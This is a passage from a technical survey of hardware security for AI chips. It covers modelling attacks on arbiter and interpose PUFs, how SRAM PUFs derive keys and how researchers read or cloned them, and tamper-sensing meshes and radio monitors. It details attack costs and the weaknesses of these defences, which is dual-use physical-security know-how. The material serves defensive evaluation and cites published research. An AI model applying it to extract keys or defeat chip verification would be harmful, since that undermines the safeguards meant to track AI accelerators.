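This lets him attack the arbiters one at a time. A close race in any one of them makes the combined bit unstable, so he can look for a set of weights for one arbiter that predicts close races where he observed instability. Instability from the other arbiters only adds noise to this search.

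Becker simulated this attack on 128-stage designs:

| Arbiters combined | Reliability of the device | Challenges and responses used | Accuracy of the model | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.5% | 150,000 | 97.6% | 1.8 hours |
| 8 | 86.2% | 300,000 | 95.3% | 3.3 hours |
| 16 | 76.0% | 500,000 | 90.8% | 30.5 hours |
| 32 | 63.7% | 2,000,000 | 83.6% | 60 hours |

Becker needed a computing cluster for these simulations, but the amount of data the attack required grew slowly enough that adding arbiters no longer protected the device. A device that combined 32 arbiters would be too unreliable for most uses. The attack also worked on data from real tags, whose responses he had combined to imitate larger designs.

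Wisiol, Graebnitz and colleagues proposed running each race many times inside the chip and using the majority result. They proved that a feasible number of votes could keep even a very large XOR design stable, which would also hide the instability that Becker's attack uses. Becker's simulations suggest that stability would have to improve greatly to stop the attack. With eight arbiters, cutting each arbiter's error rate from 2% to 0.2% raised the number of responses he needed from 300,000 to 2.5 million, which a fast chip could supply in seconds.

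### The interpose PUF and its break

The interpose PUF uses two XOR arbiter PUFs in sequence. The first one's response becomes an extra bit in the middle of the second one's challenge, and only the second one's response leaves the chip. In *The Interpose PUF* (2019), Nguyen, Sahoo and colleagues claimed to have proved it secure against all known machine-learning attacks, including those that use the reliability of its responses.

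The hidden bit defeats the simplest attack, in which an attacker guesses the bit at random and models the second part. The guess is wrong half the time, and the bit affects the final response for about half of all challenges, so the model will be wrong about a quarter of the time, however much data the attacker collects.

A year later, *Splitting the Interpose PUF* (Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues, 2020) showed that logistic regression could still recover useful information about an XOR arbiter PUF when some of its challenge bits were unknown. The team, which included three of the interpose PUF's designers (Nguyen, Rührmair and van Dijk), used this to break the interpose PUF by modelling its two parts separately.

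The largest attacks needed up to 300 million responses for a 64-bit design with eight arbiters in each part, and up to 750 million for one with a single arbiter in the first part and nine in the second. They took one to eight weeks of computing on an eight-core machine and produced models that were more than 95% accurate. At a million responses a second, someone holding the chip could collect 750 million in 12.5 minutes.

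Nguyen and colleagues had suggested that a design with eight arbiters in each part would be about as hard to attack as an XOR of 12, but the new method made it about as easy to attack as an XOR of eight. Wisiol and colleagues used simulated chips, however, and did not break every size. The hidden bit also still stops Becker's attack in its original form.

The original proof covered only particular methods of attack. Wisiol and colleagues suggest that a much stronger proof isn't realistic. If a computer can quickly calculate a PUF's responses from its delays, an attacker who guesses the delays can also check the guess quickly. Proving that no fast method can find the delays would seem to require settling whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science. Ordinary ciphers lack such a proof too, but researchers have failed to break the best of them for decades, whereas new PUF designs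 have often lasted only a few years.

### Neural networks and the newest designs

Before the 2020 attack, neural networks had already modelled interpose PUFs with up to four arbiters in each part. Wisiol and colleagues tried several simple changes to the design, and standard deep learning could model every variant. Designers therefore can't rely on attackers needing months to invent a special method for each new circuit. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) lists XOR, feed-forward and interpose designs among those that neural networks have made easier to model, and recommends testing resistance to modelling directly instead of inferring it from the number of challenges.

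Designers still combine the older ideas. *TroPUF* (2026), a study of malicious circuits hidden in PUFs, includes a design with feed-forward loops, XORs and an interposed bit. It says that feed-forward structures make PUFs harder to model, but that added complexity does not remove the vulnerability.

*InterPUF* (2026) proposes a circuit for processors made of several smaller chips on a shared base. The circuit scrambles each challenge before the race and releases only a digest of the responses. Attacks do badly against the finished system, but *InterPUF* acknowledges that this is because the interface withholds the raw responses. The attack results do not show that the underlying PUF is hard to model.

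Bellemare wrote in October 2024 that nobody had yet shown strong PUFs to be secure. Weak PUFs, which are already in wide commercial use, avoid this kind of attack because they never release their responses.

### Limiting the number of responses

A chip could refuse to answer too often. Suppose it sends 256 bits in each exchange, as Becker's tags did, and allows one exchange a minute. An attacker would then need the following time to collect the data used in the published attacks:

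| Design | Responses needed | Exchanges | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 64 stages | 640 | 3 | 3 minutes |
| XOR of 6, 64 stages | 200,000 | 782 | 13 hours |
| Interpose, 1 and 9 arbiters | 750 million | 2.9 million | 5.6 years |

The limit does not protect the plain design, because an eavesdropper has enough data to clone it after three genuine exchanges. The limit could protect a large interpose PUF in a bank card that a thief holds for an afternoon. Becker's tags had no such limit and supplied more than 5,000 bits a second, or a billion in about two days.

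The limit protects a server less well, because a dishonest owner may keep it for years. The figures in the last column will also fall if someone finds an attack that needs less data. Researchers have tried choosing the most informative challenges, as in *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023), and adding side-channel information, as in *MLMSA* (2022).

A strict lifetime limit would stop the owner too, but anyone who can reach the chip could use up its allowance and leave it unable to identify itself. The chip would also need a counter that the owner can't reset, so its security would depend on protected memory again.

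Another option is to prevent anyone from sending the same challenge twice, which blocks Becker's reliability attack. The chip and the verifier can each contribute part of the challenge, so that neither controls it. But the verifier then can't use a stored list of responses, because the challenge isn't set in advance. It needs a model of the PUF, and Becker points out that anyone who has this model can impersonate the chip.

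Gassend and colleagues had suggested a third defence in 2002, passing the responses through a hash inside the chip. The chip must first correct noise in the responses, as a weak PUF does, using stored correction data. Becker warns that an attacker can learn from this data which responses are unstable. Someone who opens the chip could also read the responses before they are hashed, which Rührmair and colleagues consider easier than measuring the delays. The extra circuits also make a strong PUF more complex and expensive.

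### What the attackers copied

None of these attackers made a second chip with the same delays. Becker's card contained an ordinary microcontroller, with no arbiter or racing signals. It stored each of the tag's weights as a five-bit integer, far less precise than the 0.01% that Gassend and colleagues had expected a virtual counterfeit to need. Rough values were enough because an arbiter outputs only which signal arrived first, and because the verifier has to tolerate the errors a genuine tag makes.

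Sixty-five weights of five bits each come to 325 bits, or about 41 bytes, which is not much longer than an ordinary 256-bit key. A good cipher can be used billions of times without revealing its key, but every response from an arbiter PUF reveals something about its weights. The circuit was still physically unclonable, since nobody could manufacture a duplicate. But the verifier checked only the circuit's behaviour, which anyone who had worked out the weights could copy as many times as they liked.

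## The SRAM PUF: deriving a key from memory cells

An SRAM PUF uses the pattern of 0s and 1s in a chip's memory when the chip powers up. SRAM, or static random-access memory, is the fast memory inside almost every processor, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. The pattern serves as a weak PUF, from which the chip derives a key. Each cell starts up largely independently of its neighbours, so an attacker who learned some of the values could not use them to calculate the rest, which is possible with an arbiter PUF. *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* (2025) calls SRAM PUFs the most commonly available kind.

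### Why a cell starts as 0 or 1

A cell stores one bit in two inverters connected in a loop. An inverter is a small circuit whose output is high when its input is low, and low when its input is high. Each inverter's output is the other's input, so the loop has two stable states, which stand for 0 and 1.

When the power comes on, both outputs start low and begin to rise. The two inverters have the same design, but random manufacturing variation makes the transistors in one of them turn on at a slightly lower voltage. That inverter's output gets ahead and forces the other one down.

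A cell with a large mismatch starts with the same value nearly every time. In a cell with almost no mismatch, electrical noise determines the value, which is close to random each time. The mismatches vary randomly from chip to chip, so two chips made from the same design start with different patterns.

### Measured errors and bias

Manufacturers don't design SRAM to have a repeatable start-up pattern, so a PUF designer has to measure how repeatable it is. In 2012, Schrijen and van der Leest, in *Comparative analysis of SRAM memories used as PUF primitives*, compared seven types of memory from chip generations between 180 and 65 nanometres. Both worked for Intrinsic-ID, a company that sold SRAM PUFs. They recorded each chip's pattern at 20 °C, switched the chip on again at other temperatures and counted the bits that had changed. Five of the seven types gave these results:

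| Memory | Mean change at 20 °C | Mean change at −40 °C | Mean change at 80 °C | Largest change in any chip | Share of 1s at 20 °C | Mean difference between chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cypress, 65 nm | 3.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 12.2% | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| Virage 32-bit, 90 nm | 2.9% | 14.8% | 6.5% | 19.6% | 49.3% | 49.7% |
| Faraday, 130 nm | 4.5% | 10.3% | 9.0% | 13.7% | 53.5% | 46.7% |
| Virage, 130 nm | 4.8% | 12.0% | 10.5% | 20.5% | 50.1% | 45.1% |
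| IDT, 180 nm | 2.8% | 6.0% | 8.4% | 9.3% | 42.1% | 48.6% |

The tests covered 8 to 40 memories of each type, so the largest change in the table is probably smaller than the worst case in a production run of millions. Raising or lowering the supply voltage by 10% made almost no difference. But how fast the voltage rises does matter, according to *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026), a survey of such designs.

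The last two columns help separate two kinds of predictability. The 180-nanometre memory has a *bias* towards 0, meaning that its cells start as 0 more often than as 1. If that were its only flaw, two chips would differ in 2 × 0.421 × 0.579 = 48.8% of their bits, which is close to the measured 48.6%. The 130-nanometre Virage memory has equal numbers of 0s and 1s, but two chips differ in only 45.1% of their bits. Cells at the same position must therefore tend to start with the same value on different chips, perhaps because of the memory's layout. A test that only counted the 1s would not detect this tendency.

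Ageing also changes the pattern. A transistor that stays switched on for years becomes slightly harder to switch on. In an SRAM cell, this weakens the transistor that holds the cell in its current state, so a cell that spends years storing its preferred value becomes less likely to start with that value. A designer can strengthen each cell's preference by storing the opposite of the start-up pattern while the chip runs. *UnTrustZone* cites earlier attacks that used ageing to disable SRAM PUFs.

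Schrijen and van der Leest did not measure ageing. Neustadter, Schrijen and Simons write in *Industry's First Certified Automotive-Grade PUF* (2026) that the SRAM PUF the chip-design company Synopsys now sells has been through tests equivalent to decades of ageing, at temperatures from −40 to 150 °C. They do not give error rates from those tests.

### From a noisy pattern to an exact key

A *fuzzy extractor* is a procedure that gets exactly the same key from a slightly different pattern each time. One common type, the code-offset method, uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can repair errors. The simplest such code repeats every bit, here 15 times.

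At enrolment, the chip does the following:

1. It reads its start-up pattern.
2. It chooses a random secret and writes out each bit of the secret 15 times.
3. It compares the result with the start-up pattern, position by position, and records a 0 where they agree and a 1 where they differ. This record, the XOR of the two strings, is called the *helper data*.
4. It stores the helper data, hashes the secret to make the key, and erases the secret and the pattern.

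To reconstruct the key at a later power-up, the chip reads the new pattern and XORs it with the helper data. This gives back the 15 copies of each secret bit, with an error wherever a cell started with a different value. The chip takes a majority vote for each bit and hashes the result.

For one secret bit with the value 1, the steps might look like this:

| | 15 cells |
|---|---|
| Pattern at enrolment | 101100111010010 |
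| Secret bit, written 15 times | 111111111111111 |
| Helper data | 010011000101101 |
| Later pattern, with two changed cells | 100100111110010 |
| Later pattern XOR helper data | 110111111011111 |
| Majority vote | 13 to 2 in favour of 1 |

Someone who reads the helper data learns that the pattern at enrolment was identical to it if the secret bit is 0, or its exact opposite if the secret bit is 1. If both patterns are equally likely, they learn nothing about the secret bit, so the chip can keep the helper data in memory that anyone can read.

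### How often the key fails

Suppose that 10% of the cells start differently from enrolment and that the errors are independent. The majority vote fails when at least 8 of the 15 cells are wrong:

probability = Σ C(15, *j*) × 0.1*ʲ* × 0.9¹⁵⁻*ʲ*, for *j* from 8 to 15

Here C(15, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cells out of 15. The sum is about 3.4 in 100,000. A 128-bit key uses 128 × 15 = 1,920 cells, and the chance that at least one of its bits is wrong is 1 − (1 − 0.000034)¹²⁸, or about 0.4%.

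| Cells that start differently | One key bit fails | A 128-bit key fails |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3 in 100 million | 1 in 240,000 |
| 10% | 3.4 in 100,000 | 1 in 230 |
| 20% | 4 in 1,000 | 42 in 100 |

The code works well at a 4% error rate, roughly the rate measured at room temperature, but is useless at 20%, close to the rate of the worst chip in the tests. Even the failure rate in the middle row is too high for most products, because about four in every 1,000 chips would fail to produce their keys at each startup.

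Most errors come from the poorly matched cells, so the failures would be concentrated in chips with too many of these cells in one group of 15. Such a chip would fail repeatedly, and restarting it might not help. Designers can reduce the problem by choosing the more stable cells at enrolment. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* describes one test, which writes a 1 to every cell, cuts the power briefly and picks out the cells that have flipped to 0. Those cells are biased strongly enough towards 0 to overcome what remains of the stored 1.

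### How bias lets the helper data leak

The helper data reveals nothing about the secret bit only if a pattern and its opposite are equally likely. In the 180-nanometre memory, 57.9% of the cells start as 0, so a group of 15 cells will usually contain more 0s than 1s. The helper data is a copy of the pattern if the secret bit is 0 and the opposite of the pattern if the bit is 1, so it probably contains mostly 0s in the first case and mostly 1s in the second.

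An attacker can therefore guess each secret bit by checking which value is more common in the helper data. Each guess would be correct about 73% of the time, without the attacker touching the PUF. The chance that all 128 guesses are correct is about 1 in 10¹⁷, compared with 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ for a truly random key. If he can test his guesses on something encrypted with the key, he can then try the next most likely keys.

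More repetition makes the key more reliable but worsens the leak. With a 10% error rate, the designer would need about 45 copies of each bit to reduce key failures to one in a billion. An attacker who read the helper data from a memory with the same bias could then guess each secret bit correctly about 86% of the time.

### Why real designs combine codes

A second code can correct the errors that remain after a short repetition code, which uses fewer cells than a long repetition code alone. Schrijen and van der Leest designed an extractor for the worst results in their tests, with 21% of the cells wrong:

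1. A repetition code with 11 copies reduces the error rate from 21% to about 1.5%.
2. A BCH code, which spreads each secret bit over many positions, takes the results in blocks of 255. It can correct up to 21 errors in a block, and on average there are about four.
3. Each block contains 115 secret bits, so three blocks give 345.
4. A hash compresses the 345 bits into a 128-bit key.

The whole design uses 8,415 cells, or about one kilobyte of memory, and fails less than once in a billion attempts. Repetition alone would take about 40,000 cells to protect 345 bits equally well.

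The hash in the last step compensates for what an attacker may already know about the secret. Schrijen and van der Leest estimated from the noise and regularities in their least favourable memory that each bit would yield at most 0.38 bits of usable secrecy, so a 128-bit key would need at least 337 secret bits. Since 0.38 is an upper limit, a designer still has to work out how much a particular code leaks with a particular memory. Neustadter and colleagues say that Synopsys's newer product also includes a step to remove bias.

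Error correction takes computing time and energy, which are scarce in the smallest devices. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) proposes a simpler code for sensors that run on energy collected from their surroundings.

### How widely manufacturers use it

Neustadter and colleagues claim that more than 1.5 billion devices contain the technology Synopsys sells, a count that comes from Synopsys itself. By 2013 the chipmakers Microsemi and NXP had announced products with SRAM PUFs; NXP's were for smart cards.

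The main attraction of an SRAM PUF is that the chip needs little or no extra circuitry. The security software company wolfSSL offers a version that runs entirely in software and derives 256-bit keys from a chip's existing memory. The software has to read the start-up pattern before any program overwrites it, and has to prevent anyone else from reading it. *DUFT* (2026) demonstrates an SRAM PUF on an ordinary microcontroller board but treats it only as a proof of concept, because a real product would need its debugging connection disabled and its memory protected against readout.

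### A physical copy of one chip's memory

Researchers have made a physical copy of an SRAM PUF, a step that was not needed to defeat the arbiter PUF. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013), Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin read the start-up pattern of one chip and then altered the memory of a second chip until it started with the same pattern. They used a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and deposits material on a very small scale and that chip companies use to repair prototypes. By trimming or disconnecting a transistor in a cell, they could choose the cell's start-up value. Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues (2013) add in *Invasive PUF Analysis* that the altered memory still worked normally.

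The team believed this was the first physical clone of any PUF, though the target was their own demonstration version, not a commercial security chip. The result contradicts the usual claim that nobody can reproduce the random variation. A forger only has to make each mismatch large enough and in the right direction, without matching its exact size.

A forger who has read the start-up pattern would rarely need a physical clone, because he can combine the pattern with the public helper data, calculate the key and load it into any computer. A clone would be useful mainly against a system that runs only on a particular model of chip and reads the memory itself.

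### Reading the cells with a laser

The forger's harder task is reading the pattern. Nedospasov and colleagues scanned a laser across the back of an ATmega328P, an inexpensive microcontroller. The laser warms one transistor at a time. This produces a tiny voltage, whose effect on the chip's supply current depends on whether the cell holds a 0 or a 1. A map of the current shows the contents of the memory.

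In *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* (2014), Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues published a similar image of the memory in a 180-nanometre microcontroller, made with 1,300-nanometre laser light. They argue that SRAM PUFs provide poor evidence of tampering, although vendors promote tamper evidence as an advantage. An attacker can remove up to 99% of the chip's thickness without changing the start-up pattern. Manufacturers want a pattern that survives heat, cold and age, and a pattern that stable is also likely to survive an attack.

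The attacker needs expensive equipment, but many laboratories have it because chip companies use the same machines to find manufacturing faults. These results come from old chips. A memory cell in the newest processors has less than a hundredth of the area of a 180-nanometre cell, so a laser spot of the same size would cover many cells. Reading individual bits on those processors would probably be much harder, though these results don't show how much.

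### Recovering the key by interrupting the power

In *On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs*, Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann describe an attack that doesn't require opening the chip. It works on devices that reuse the PUF's memory for other data and overwrite it with a known value. When the power goes off, the cells lose that value at different times. In the two 65-nanometre chips the team tested, all the cells had lost it after about two milliseconds.

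After a very short interruption, almost all of the memory therefore still holds the known value. After a slightly longer one, a few more cells have returned to their start-up values. An attacker who can see how the device's answers change from one step to the next has to work out only a few unknown bits at a time, instead of the whole pattern.

The team used a pulse generator and other common laboratory equipment. For a 128-bit key with eight cells behind each bit, they estimated about 10¹⁶ calculations, or roughly two months on one processor. The work is easy to divide among many processors.

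A manufacturer can prevent the attack by reserving some memory for the PUF alone, or by making the chip wait until the old data has faded. Oren and colleagues consider these measures impractical for the smallest devices, such as radio tags and medical implants. A data-centre GPU could easily spare a kilobyte of memory.

### Attacks reported in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has focused on reading secrets from running chips rather than on SRAM PUFs. *Chypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that combines laser imaging with a sudden drop in supply voltage that stops the chip's activity but preserves its memory contents. According to Ruhr University Bochum (2025), the attack affects FPGAs, chips whose circuits a customer can configure after purchase.

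*SRAM Has No Chill* exploits the separate power supplies that many chips have for different parts. An attacker can keep the memory powered while the rest of the chip is off and then recover the memory's contents. Neither attack has to reproduce the start-up pattern. A key derived from an SRAM PUF is as exposed to such methods as any other key if it is in the chip's memory or registers at the time.

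### The derived key is an ordinary key

After the last hash, the chip holds a key like the one Nvidia burns into a GPU's fuses, and signs messages with it in the same way. The PUF changes how the chip stores the key between uses, but a verifier can't tell from a signature whether the key came from a PUF, a fuse or a file on a laptop.

The difference in storage is still useful. Bellemare notes that imaging can reveal a key stored in fuses, whereas a chip with an SRAM PUF contains no key when it is switched off.

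Neustadter and colleagues point out that the chip can also create its own secret, so nobody has to load one during manufacture. This does not remove the risk of false certificates.

A smuggler who owns the server can switch it on whenever he likes. The PUF gives no protection if he extracts the key while the chip is using it, as in the TEE.fail attack. It also doesn't prevent a relay or stop him from moving the server to another country.

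Theft of the start-up pattern is in one way worse than theft of a stored key. If the chip enrols again with a new random secret, it gets a new key and new helper data, but an attacker who knows the pattern can XOR it with the new helper data to recover the new secret. The chip would have to use different memory cells, if it has any that the attacker hasn't read.

### Whether the PUF is worth adding

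Researchers and vendors disagree about how much security the change in storage adds. *Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) concluded that SRAM PUFs only marginally improve on conventional key storage, because standard fault-finding equipment can recover the full pattern. Helfmeier and colleagues add that an attacker can often ignore the PUF. If the PUF protects encrypted data, the chip must decrypt the data to use it, and the attacker can then read it with fine probes.

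Neustadter and colleagues say that keys protected in this way are "nearly impossible" to clone, extract or steal, even for someone who has the chip. They list protections against side-channel attacks, deliberately caused faults and reverse engineering, and several security certificates for the technology. Certification usually involves tests by an independent laboratory, so it is better evidence than the vendor's own description. But they report no results from attacks on the product, and the academic attacks were mostly on ordinary microcontrollers and test chips without such protections.

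The two sides partly have different attackers in mind. An SRAM PUF is a clear improvement over a key in unprotected memory, which anyone with a debugging cable may be able to read. There is much weaker evidence that it would stop a well-equipped laboratory with months to work on one chip, and a state that wanted to hide AI accelerators from treaty inspectors could afford such a laboratory.

Helfmeier and colleagues argue that the response should depend on the condition of the whole device, so that physical tampering destroys the key. An SRAM PUF can't do this because the start-up pattern depends only on the transistors in its cells. Designers have therefore also built PUFs into the coatings and covers around a chip, so that an attacker has to damage the PUF to reach what it protects.

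## Enclosures that detect their own opening

The oldest way to make tampering destroy a key is to wrap a circuit board in a mesh of fine conductive tracks, keep the key in memory that needs constant power, and add a circuit that erases the memory if a track breaks. This method does not use a PUF. It produces one kind of hardware security module, a device that stores and uses cryptographic keys. *Physical Tamper Resistance* traces the need for such devices to the shared computers of the 1960s, whose operating systems had too many bugs to protect keys or bank customers' PINs.

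A mesh also protects the connections between chips, which a PUF inside one chip can't do. An attacker would have to get through the mesh before fitting an interposer like the one in the TEE.fail attack. *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018) gives another reason to surround the whole board, which is that many chips have little protection of their own because developing them is slow and expensive.

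### The mesh around IBM's coprocessors

The IBM 4758, from the late 1990s, is a small computer on an expansion card. In *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, Smith and Weingart (1998) argue that distant users must be able to verify that they are dealing with the right program on an untampered device.

*Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues, 2001) describes a card that senses attempts to penetrate it, extreme temperatures, unusual voltages and radiation. If the card detects any of these, its hardware overwrites the battery-backed memory with zeros. The designers used hardware for this because they considered software too slow and unreliable.

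The card also has flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. No circuit is guaranteed enough power to erase flash during an attack, so the card encrypts any secrets it stores there and keeps the encryption key in the battery-backed memory. After tampering, the card may still run its programs, but it can no longer prove its identity. Each card generates its own secrets, so breaking one card does not reveal the keys in the others.

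*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes the mesh on a later IBM card, the 4765. The mesh is a flexible plastic envelope with tracks printed on four layers, no more than 0.3 millimetres apart on the most sensitive one. The layout varies from card to card, so an attacker can't rely on what they learned by dismantling another card. Opaque resin covers the envelope, and a sensor inside detects light.

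### What the top level of FIPS 140 requires

FIPS 140 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, and its highest level is 4. The 4758 earned the first level 4 certificate, as Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*.

According to *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021), a module rated level 3 or higher must detect physical attacks and erase its secrets. Fairly simple hardware can meet the level 3 requirement. One Amazon module with that rating has a hard metal case and a switch that responds when someone removes the cover.

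Level 4 also covers attackers who use heat, cold or abnormal voltages to make the protection fail. Weingart (1999), in *4758 PCI Cryptographic Adapter/Secure Processor*, lists the card's responses:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Voltage or temperature outside the operating range | reset |
| Voltage or temperature extreme enough to cause damage | erase the secrets |
| Battery low | warning |
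| Battery failed | erase the secrets |

The designers also had to prevent extreme conditions from imprinting data on the memory, because a trace might then survive the erasure.

Two modules at the same security level can have very different meshes. Immler and colleagues took apart a level 4 HP module whose mesh was a single loop of tracks a millimetre wide and a millimetre apart. They point out that some attack on an enclosure is always possible, so certification schemes rate how much effort it takes. Drilling a hole counts as a successful attack only if someone uses the hole to get at a secret.

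IBM (2023) states that its newer 4770 card meets level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the second version of the standard. NIST, the US standards agency, has moved the certificate for another recent card, the 4769, to its historical list. *Certificate #4079* gives the reason as "sunsetting", not a security flaw.

### Known breaks, and the cost of the battery

Staat and colleagues knew of no successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art hardware security module. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* likewise reports no known physical attack on the 4758. Researchers at Cambridge did extract a key from the card, but they exploited weaknesses in its software and left the mesh intact.

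This record is much better than that of the seals tested at Los Alamos, but it is hard to know how much it proves. Manufacturers publish few details of their designs, and a government that had broken one would probably keep it secret. Simpler products have done worse. Staat and colleagues cite a demonstration in which researchers used needles to bypass the tamper protection of two card-payment terminals.

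The mesh needs power at all times. IBM says the 4758 is protected from the moment it leaves the factory, so the cold in an aircraft hold can set off its tamper detection. Manufacturers typically ship such cards in insulated boxes with gel packs. The 4765 is specified to operate only between 10 and 35 °C, and it loses its keys if its battery runs out.

### A cover that supplies the key

Immler and colleagues replaced the battery with a PUF. Their 2019 cover is a flexible printed circuit, 14 centimetres square and a quarter of a millimetre thick. Sixteen transmitting electrodes cross sixteen receiving ones. Each of the 256 crossings acts as a capacitor, and small variations in etching make its capacitance slightly different on every cover. Any maker of flexible circuits can produce this cover, whereas a 2018 version, an envelope, needed a special manufacturing process.

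When the device starts, a circuit under the cover does the following:

1. It checks every electrode for breaks and short circuits.
2. It measures the difference in capacitance between two neighbouring signal electrodes at each receiving electrode. The subtraction removes the roughly 45 picofarads that they have in common and leaves a random difference, typically about 0.03 picofarads.
3. It sorts each of the 128 differences into one of 40 ranges.
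4. It corrects errors with a fuzzy extractor, as an SRAM PUF does, and derives the key that decrypts the device's data.

No key exists while the device is off, so there is nothing to erase. Someone can drill through the cover during that time without setting off an alarm, but the damage changes the capacitances, so the device can't derive the right key when it next starts. While the device is running, the same electrodes monitor the cover, and an alarm erases the decrypted data.

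Each difference provides 3.46 bits of secrecy by a cautious estimate, or about 440 bits for the whole cover. That leaves room for a 128-bit or 256-bit key, although error correction uses up part of the total.

At room temperature, at most about 0.1% of the differences fell into the wrong range. At that rate, about one start in eight would have at least one error to correct. Between −20 and 60 °C, the differences drifted by up to about a quarter of a range's width, and typically fewer than three to five of the 128 were wrong. The room-temperature statistics come from 115 covers, but the temperature test used only three covers and one measuring circuit, without the final resin.

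### Drilling and repairing the cover

The tracks and the gaps between them are 0.1 millimetres wide, so a 0.3-millimetre hole always cuts at least one electrode of each kind, and a 0.2-millimetre hole always cuts at least one electrode. A 0.1-millimetre hole may cut none, but a drill that fine can go only about 1.5 millimetres deep, and the circuit board is 7.4 millimetres below the cover's surface. Immler and colleagues think a practical attack would need a drill of at least 0.5 millimetres.

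They drilled several covers and repaired some of the damage with very thin copper wire:

| Attack | Differences changed, out of 128 | Secrecy an attacker would have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole, no repair | at least 23 | 80 bits |
| 5 mm hole, repaired | 18 | 62 bits |
| 0.3 mm hole, repaired | 8 | about 28 bits |

Twenty-eight bits is about 270 million possibilities, which an ordinary computer could try quickly. The team acknowledges that guessing would be feasible after either repair. The team made the 5-millimetre attack easier than a real one by repairing one layer before mounting the cover, opening the target chip in advance and leaving out the heatsink. It could not say how an attacker would read the remaining capacitances through a single 0.3-millimetre hole.

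A second measurement, of the total capacitance at each crossing, detected both repairs. But it only triggers an alarm and does not contribute to the key, so an attacker who copied the raw measurements could calculate the key elsewhere and ignore the alarm. The team suggests using the second measurement to derive the key as well in future.

It is difficult to decide how many errors to correct for such a cover. Heat or cold can cause up to about five errors, and the most careful repair after drilling left eight. A code that corrected eight would make the device more reliable in extreme temperatures, but would also correct the damage from that attack. An attacker would therefore work at the temperature at which the device was enrolled, where few errors come from heat or cold and the code can use most of its capacity to correct those from drilling.

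### Radio waves inside a server

Staat and colleagues protected a whole server by filling its metal case with radio waves. One antenna sends a signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz, and another measures the strength of the signal that arrives. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so a foreign object changes that strength at many frequencies.

For each frequency, the software compares the present strength *b* with the strength *a* in a reference measurement:

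difference = 1 − 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²)

The difference is 0 if nothing has changed. If the signal falls to half its former strength, the difference is 0.2, whether the signal was originally strong or faint. The software averages the differences over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

A robot imitated probing attacks by lowering metal needles through pre-drilled holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick at a depth of 16 millimetres. It was much less sensitive near the walls, and a 0.3-millimetre needle had no noticeable effect until it was about 10 millimetres inside.

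A working server was harder to monitor. Switching on the power supply and then the main fans changed the signal abruptly, and the processors' temperature rose and fell by more than 20 °C with their workload. These effects were strongest at certain frequencies, so the team took 300 readings of the untouched server under varying loads and from then on ignored the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most.

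Over the next ten days, the robot repeatedly inserted a 1-millimetre needle to a depth of 40 millimetres at 117 positions while the workload alternated between idle and full.

| Equipment | Positions detected | Time for one measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory analyser | 114 to 116 of 117 | 0.25 seconds |
| Radio chips costing less than $5 each | 90 to 108 of 117 | 0.7 seconds |

The test produced no false alarms, but only because the team set the threshold after seeing the measurements, just high enough to avoid them. A threshold fixed in advance might do worse, particularly during transport, when temperature, humidity and vibration would vary more than in the test.

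The 117 positions were also the well-covered ones. The robot could reach 170 positions in the server, and most of the other 53 were in an area that the waves hardly reached. The underside of the main circuit board would probably be another blind spot. More antennas could cover some of these areas.

The prototype averages ten measurements, so each reading takes about 2.5 seconds with the analyser and 7 seconds with the cheap chips. An attacker who needs only a second or two could finish before the alarm. An attacker could also use a plastic needle to carry a wire thinner than 0.05 millimetres, which would disturb the waves less. Staat and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

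### Checking a room from a distance

The radio monitor in a server has to be trustworthy, because it determines whether the alarm goes off. Several of the same researchers later designed a system for an inspector who trusts none of the equipment on site (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023, *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*). They intended it for monitoring stored nuclear warheads and tested it in a six-metre steel shipping container with empty steel drums inside.

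Two antennas stood in the middle of the room, surrounded by 20 small aluminium mirrors, each on a motor with 200 positions. This setup makes the room a strong PUF. The challenge is a setting of all the mirrors, and the response is the signal strength at 100 frequencies.

1. The inspector installs the apparatus and seals the room.
2. She records the responses to random mirror settings in a secret list, as in the bank-card example, and takes the list away.
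3. From her office, she sends the host a random setting about once a minute. Most are decoys, and a few come from her list, but the host can't tell which.
4. The host's equipment turns the mirrors, measures the response and sends it back within a short time limit.
5. If the setting was on her list, she compares the two responses and then deletes the entry.

Each measurement takes about 0.4 seconds, so an inspector who wants to check one response an hour for a year could record all the responses she needs in about an hour.

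Moving one drum by a millimetre changed the response by more than three standard deviations above its usual variation. Moving it 7.5 millimetres had as much effect as removing it. These results are averages over 100 mirror settings, so a single check could miss a one-millimetre movement.

Responses to the same setting stayed similar over four weeks. If their variation follows a bell curve, a threshold at three standard deviations would reject about one genuine response in 740. With one check an hour, the inspector would get a false alarm about once a month, which she could check by trying another setting from her list.

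The system also can't show what is inside a closed drum, because radio waves do not pass through steel. The test did not explore this limitation. Someone might go unnoticed if they entered between two queries, emptied a drum and put it back in exactly the same place. The frequent decoys leave about a minute to do this.

### Attempts to imitate the room

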